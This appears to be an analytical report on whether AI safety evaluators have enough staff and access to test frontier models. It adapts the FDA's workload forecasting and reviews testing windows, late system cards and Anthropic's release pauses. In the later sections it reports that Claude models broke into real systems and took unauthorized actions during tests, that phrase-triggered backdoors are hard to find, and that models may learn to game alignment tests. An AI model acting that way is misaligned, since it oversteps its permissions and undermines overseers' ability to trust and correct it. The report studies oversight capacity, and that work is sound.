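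An organisation's workload may require more new staff than its hiring record suggests it is likely to get. The FDA caps its planned hiring at the largest net increase it achieved in any of the previous five years. By the same rule, METR could plan to add perhaps eight to ten people a year, even if its workload required 20.

Eastern Research Group, a consultancy the FDA hired to evaluate the method, found that the method's staffing forecasts had been within 10% of the actual figures every year. The forecasts were least accurate for biosimilars, close copies of biological drugs. The FDA tended to underestimate that work because it received few submissions and had little past data when it built the forecasting models. AI developers would have the same difficulty, since even Anthropic released only 12 models in the first eleven months of 2026.

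Developers would also have to change how they estimate the hours per item. A three-year average is sensible for drug reviews, which change slowly. If the hours per AI assessment rose by 28% a year, an average of the previous three years would underestimate the next year's hours by 38%. Developers would need to rely mostly on their latest assessments and adjust for tests they plan to add or automate.

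The FDA's records also show that the review work included in the forecasts took up only 25% to 42% of all recorded hours across its programmes for new drugs, biosimilars and generic drugs. The rest went to leave, training, administration, research, policy and other activities. At the main drug centre, the share for new drugs was 38% in 2024, so a full-time employee provided about 790 hours of review work a year. If METR had the same share, its 35 people would spend about 28,000 of their roughly 73,000 hours a year on comparable work.

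### Using the method for AI

A Massachusetts bill illustrates how the method might work for AI. Irwin reports that it would require independent evaluations of models' catastrophic risks roughly every four months, and annual checks of whether companies follow their own safety practices.

If the bill covered five developers and each needed a risk evaluation every four months, there would be 15 evaluations a year. If each took four people six weeks, the total would be 14,400 hours. At 790 hours per person, that would require 18 people, about half of METR's total staff. An evaluator that could hire only eight people a year would have to plan for eight, who would cost about $3.6 million a year at the $454,000 per person used earlier for CAISSI. The work of the other ten would have to be automated, given to another evaluator or done later.

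The FDA's system also funds the staff it forecasts. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes similar funding for AI, using fees from developers that choose to take part. A federal clearinghouse would use the fees to help pay for accredited auditors and would assign them to companies. If the fees rose with the number of assessments, funding would grow with the workload. But Barnes's difficulty in hiring suggests that money alone would not fill the posts quickly.

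To use the FDA's method, a developer would have to record:

- every assessed item, including those it never releases, and whether it is a new model, a variant, an update or a product
- whether the item got the full set of tests or a reduced one
- the hours that employees, contractors and outside experts spend on each item, divided into running tests, reading transcripts, expert red-teaming and writing
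- the hours spent building tests and tools that serve several models, and the hours spent on monitoring after release
- the assessment hours its staff have left after research, training, leave and other work
- the releases it expects in the coming year, its vacancies, and how many people it has managed to hire in past years
- the difference between its forecast and the hours it actually needed

Most of this would take little effort if staff already recorded their time by project. The FDA asks its staff to enter their hours by the end of each two-week pay period and aims for 95% of them to do so. Recording time is harder for people who do several kinds of work each day, but an estimate every two weeks would still be far better than any data outsiders have now.

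A developer wouldn't have to publish all of these records. Planned releases are commercially sensitive, and the hours spent on a particular danger might show attackers where testing is thin. The developer could instead set its first year's hours to 100 and publish how the work and the staff time changed from there. Outsiders could then see whether the ratio of work to staff time was rising without learning how many people the company employs.

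## Checking the result against signs of overload

The middle estimate for 2026, an 8% rise in work per staff hour, is too small to be sure of. If the work is outgrowing the staff, testers would probably have less time with each model, skip some tests, do others less thoroughly, or delay the release. All of these can leave public evidence, though each can also happen for reasons unrelated to staffing.

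### How long outside testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing windows disclosed for models up to GPT-5.5, with quotations from system cards and METR's reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The table below adds METR's time with Claude Opus 5.5. Its last column is a rough conversion to working days.

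| Model | Release | Outside tester | Disclosed time | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | outside experts | recruiting began 7 months before launch | unknown |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | several groups | "a number of weeks" | unknown |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | outside red-teamers | about 2.5 months before launch | up to 50 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days | 8 |
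| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week | up to 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks | 10 |
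| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | autumn 2026 | METR | 10 working days | 10 |

The windows didn't shrink steadily. The long periods for GPT-4 and GPT-4o aren't comparable with the later rows because they cover whole red-teaming programmes, in which a single tester may have had far less time. Following one tester at one developer is more useful. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks during 2025, then fell to two. Its time with Anthropic's models rose from one week to two between early 2025 and autumn 2026. But UK AISI had only three working days with Opus 4.6, about half as long as with Opus 4.5.

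Time pressure across Anthropic would probably have shortened CAISI's testing window too, but that window stayed at one week for both Opus models. UK AISI's shorter window could reflect late access to the model or other work at the institute.

The sources also give different lengths for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini: 15 days in OpenAI's system card and three weeks in METR's report. The two figures agree if OpenAI meant working days.

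In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks for testing. UK AISI's complaint about limited time with GPT-6 Astra fits that account, but the table has only one testing window from after April, and it is ten working days long. Developers and evaluators don't disclose most windows. Developers may be more eager to disclose long windows, while evaluators have a reason to mention short ones as a caveat to their results, so the disclosed windows could be biased in either direction.

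The length of a testing window, even when accurate, is a poor guide to the hours worked. Microsoft's red team had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 over several weeks, more people than METR employs in total. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so this wasn't an independent test, but it shows how much work can fit into a few weeks when enough people are available.

### The 20-day standard

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. Under AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, substantially new systems also often need at least 20. None of the single-tester windows in the table clearly reaches this length. GPT-5 came closest, because METR received its first version of the model exactly four weeks before launch. But METR's evaluation took three weeks, and it isn't clear whether METR kept its access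 until launch day. Executive Order 14409 allows the US government up to 30 days, though only for cyber tests.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. With a longer window, the developer has to assign employees to oversee the work and may have to delay the release. The model can also change so much in four weeks that the evaluators end up testing a different version from the one customers get.

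A rough calculation suggests that a lack of evaluators isn't the main reason for one-week windows. Giving a 20-day test to each of the 34 models counted earlier for 2026 would take 680 testing days. The first eleven months of the year had about 240 working days, so one organization testing all the models would have had about three tests running at any time. With four people on each test, it would need 12 people, or about half of METR's technical staff. That would be possible, but it would leave METR much less time for research.

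The cluster of nine releases in September and early October is a bigger problem for staffing. If seven of their four-week windows had overlapped, the evaluator would have needed 28 people at once, more than METR's whole technical staff. Sharing the models among several evaluators or testing the weaker ones less would help.

A simpler explanation for the short windows is that they follow the developers' own schedules. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can finish automated comparisons with older models within days. More demanding tests of a model near a danger threshold take a few days to a couple of weeks after assessors receive it. If outside testers get the same version at about the same time, they will have a week or two.

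A developer that waits longer can lose ground to its competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a developer three months ahead, extending a one-week window to four weeks could use up almost a quarter of its lead, even if it hired more evaluators.

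Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited access because companies don't have to let anyone test their private models, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. This explains why evaluators can't insist on 20 days. It explains changes over time less well, because access was already voluntary in 2023 and METR's windows grew longer under the same system.

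### Declined, late and missing assessments

Apollo Research received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, before the model's launch on 5 February. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken significant time. Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than these dates suggest.

This is the clearest case of an assessment that didn't happen for lack of time. UK AISI and CAISI did test Opus 4.6 in a week or less, so there was time to run some tests but apparently not to design new ones. More staff might have helped Apollo, which had about 19 people in 2025, prepare the experiments before the model arrived. But nobody can fully prepare for how a new model will behave, and Apollo hasn't said that it was short of people.

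Late system cards are harder to interpret, partly because a company can finish its tests on time and still publish the results late. In 2025, OpenAI and Google each published a safety document about three weeks after giving customers access, OpenAI for deep research and Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4. A staff shortage could plausibly explain the delay at xAI, which had only two or three safety staff by Olson's later count, but it is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI and Google, which had far more. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI first offered deep research only to its highest-paying subscribers, so both may have thought that a full card could be published later.

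A company may publish no system card for a model because it decided the model didn't need one, as with GPT-4.1. Skipping cards for models below the frontier might save scarce staff time, but a company with plenty of staff could reasonably do the same.

Technical limits can also reduce the number of tests. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. If an evaluator plans 10,000 test runs and the developer allows 1,000 a day, the tests will take ten days whether the evaluator has five people or 50. Developers may set such caps because computing power is scarce, or because they see no reason to give outsiders more.

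The kind of access evaluators have also matters, because more staff or time can't make up for limited access. Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. Some hidden faults, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase, are much easier to find by examining the model's internals.

At Anthropic, the volume of material caused a gap in coverage. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Because there were about 141,000 transcripts and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, it used AI agents to search them. The search found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff discovered that group in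 August while collecting transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further incidents of similar severity. At 20 minutes per transcript, reviewing those 9.2 million by hand would have taken nearly 1,500 full-time staff a year, so hiring enough people to read them all was never realistic. A few more staff might still have helped by checking which transcripts belonged in the first search.

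### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is a good example of limited depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They had only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

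About two weeks later, METR published a deeper study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had provided extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

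According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which of them depended on the missing evidence. So a published review can contain little evidence even when the evaluators had plenty of time, staff and access.

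The reviews also come late. METR published its verdict on the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it covers. By then Anthropic had released at least four newer models: Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. METR (2026) published its review of part of the February risk report in May. Its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report came out on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release.

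Some of the delay comes from exchanges with the developer. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR (2026) assessed the 11 February version of the report, received a revised version from Anthropic on 3 March, and reviewed that too. A larger team could have read the report faster, but it would still have had to wait for Anthropic's changes.

METR can also work without a launch deadline. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, about as long as the Code's 20 business days, but an even split among the four companies would have given each only about a week.

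The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. The objection about staff is plausible, given METR's size and its trouble with hiring, but more staff wouldn't resolve the other two.

Assessments may also be shallow because the science is immature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. An evaluator with unlimited staff and access would have the same problem, although more researchers could help develop better methods.

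### When the release waits

In 2026 Anthropic also held back models until the safety work had caught up, rather than rush its tests. It made the first changes in August, after the break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes those incidents to poor operational security and to models willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and paused work on new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous work.

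On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced further steps. Some news reports ran two of them together, but they affect different models:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) better against theft and to improve its alignment.
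- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers, or filters, that block misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that these were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

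The staffing changes are more direct evidence of a shortage than the delays are. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Olson's count in March implied about 170 safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Even if most of them worked at Anthropic, the moves would increase its safety staff far faster than the 30% a year assumed in the middle estimate.

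A company doesn't usually take more than 100 people off building its main product unless it thinks the other work needs them. But these people will mostly build protections, and only some of them may ever assess a model. Assessment could therefore gain far fewer staff hours than if all of them worked on it. The transfers also came too late in the year to make much difference to 2026 as a whole.

Reassigning staff is much faster than hiring, but it only works for some jobs. A pretraining engineer can probably learn to secure a test environment within weeks, but can't replace a virologist. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research don't have hundreds of product engineers to reassign, so they can't relieve a shortage this way as a developer can.

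The delays have other possible explanations. Building better classifiers may be mainly a technical problem that takes time however many people work on it. Anthropic was also under public pressure. According to Nolan, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic wasn't a safe AI lab. Amodei says no incident led to the pretraining delay, and he presents such steps partly as an example for other companies.

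OpenAI also paused its model training, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced it to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A sudden security problem can overwhelm a team whose ordinary workload is manageable, so this pause isn't good evidence of a long-term staff shortage.

### Telling a staff shortage from an access shortage

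An evaluator has a staff shortage if it has too few people to make full use of the access it already has. It has an access shortage if its people are ready but lack the time, the model or the information. Both produce a short, cautious report that looks the same from outside, but hiring can fix only a staff shortage.

The two shortages should look different in these situations:

| Observation | More likely cause |
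|---|---|
| An evaluator turns down models it could test, or leaves part of a window unused | Staff |
| It hires more testers and finishes more tests in windows of the same length | Staff |
| It gets a longer window and finishes more tests with the same people | Access |
| Its testers often wait for a model or reach a usage cap | Access |
| It has permanent access to a company, but its reviews remain shallow | Staff, or a lack of good methods |

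Some of the evidence already favours limited access over short staffing as the explanation. UK AISI's 17 days without new models in September, for example, had nothing to do with its staffing. METR's two reviews of the August risk report also support this explanation. The second review went far deeper, although METR can't have grown much in the two weeks between them. The main known difference is that Anthropic had shared much more data. METR may have assigned more people to the second review, however, so this isn't proof.

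An evaluator's lack of access can also result from a staff shortage at the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone at the company has to set up secure access and oversee the testers, and the people who know how may not have time. In that case, the evaluator could hire 20 people and still get no more testing time, while the developer might solve the problem by appointing one person to coordinate outside tests.

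CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, with access similar to that of employees. If this access lasts, a launch date will no longer limit how long they can work. If METR's reviews become deeper and faster in 2027 with about the same number of people, access was probably the main limit. If METR instead has to choose which of Anthropic's models to examine, it needs more staff.

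Evaluators could make overload much easier to judge by publishing, with each assessment, how many days they were offered and how many they used, how many people worked on it, and which planned tests they didn't finish and why. They could also publish a yearly count of the models they turned down. Turning down ten models because nobody was free would be strong evidence of a staff shortage, but outsiders currently wouldn't hear about it.
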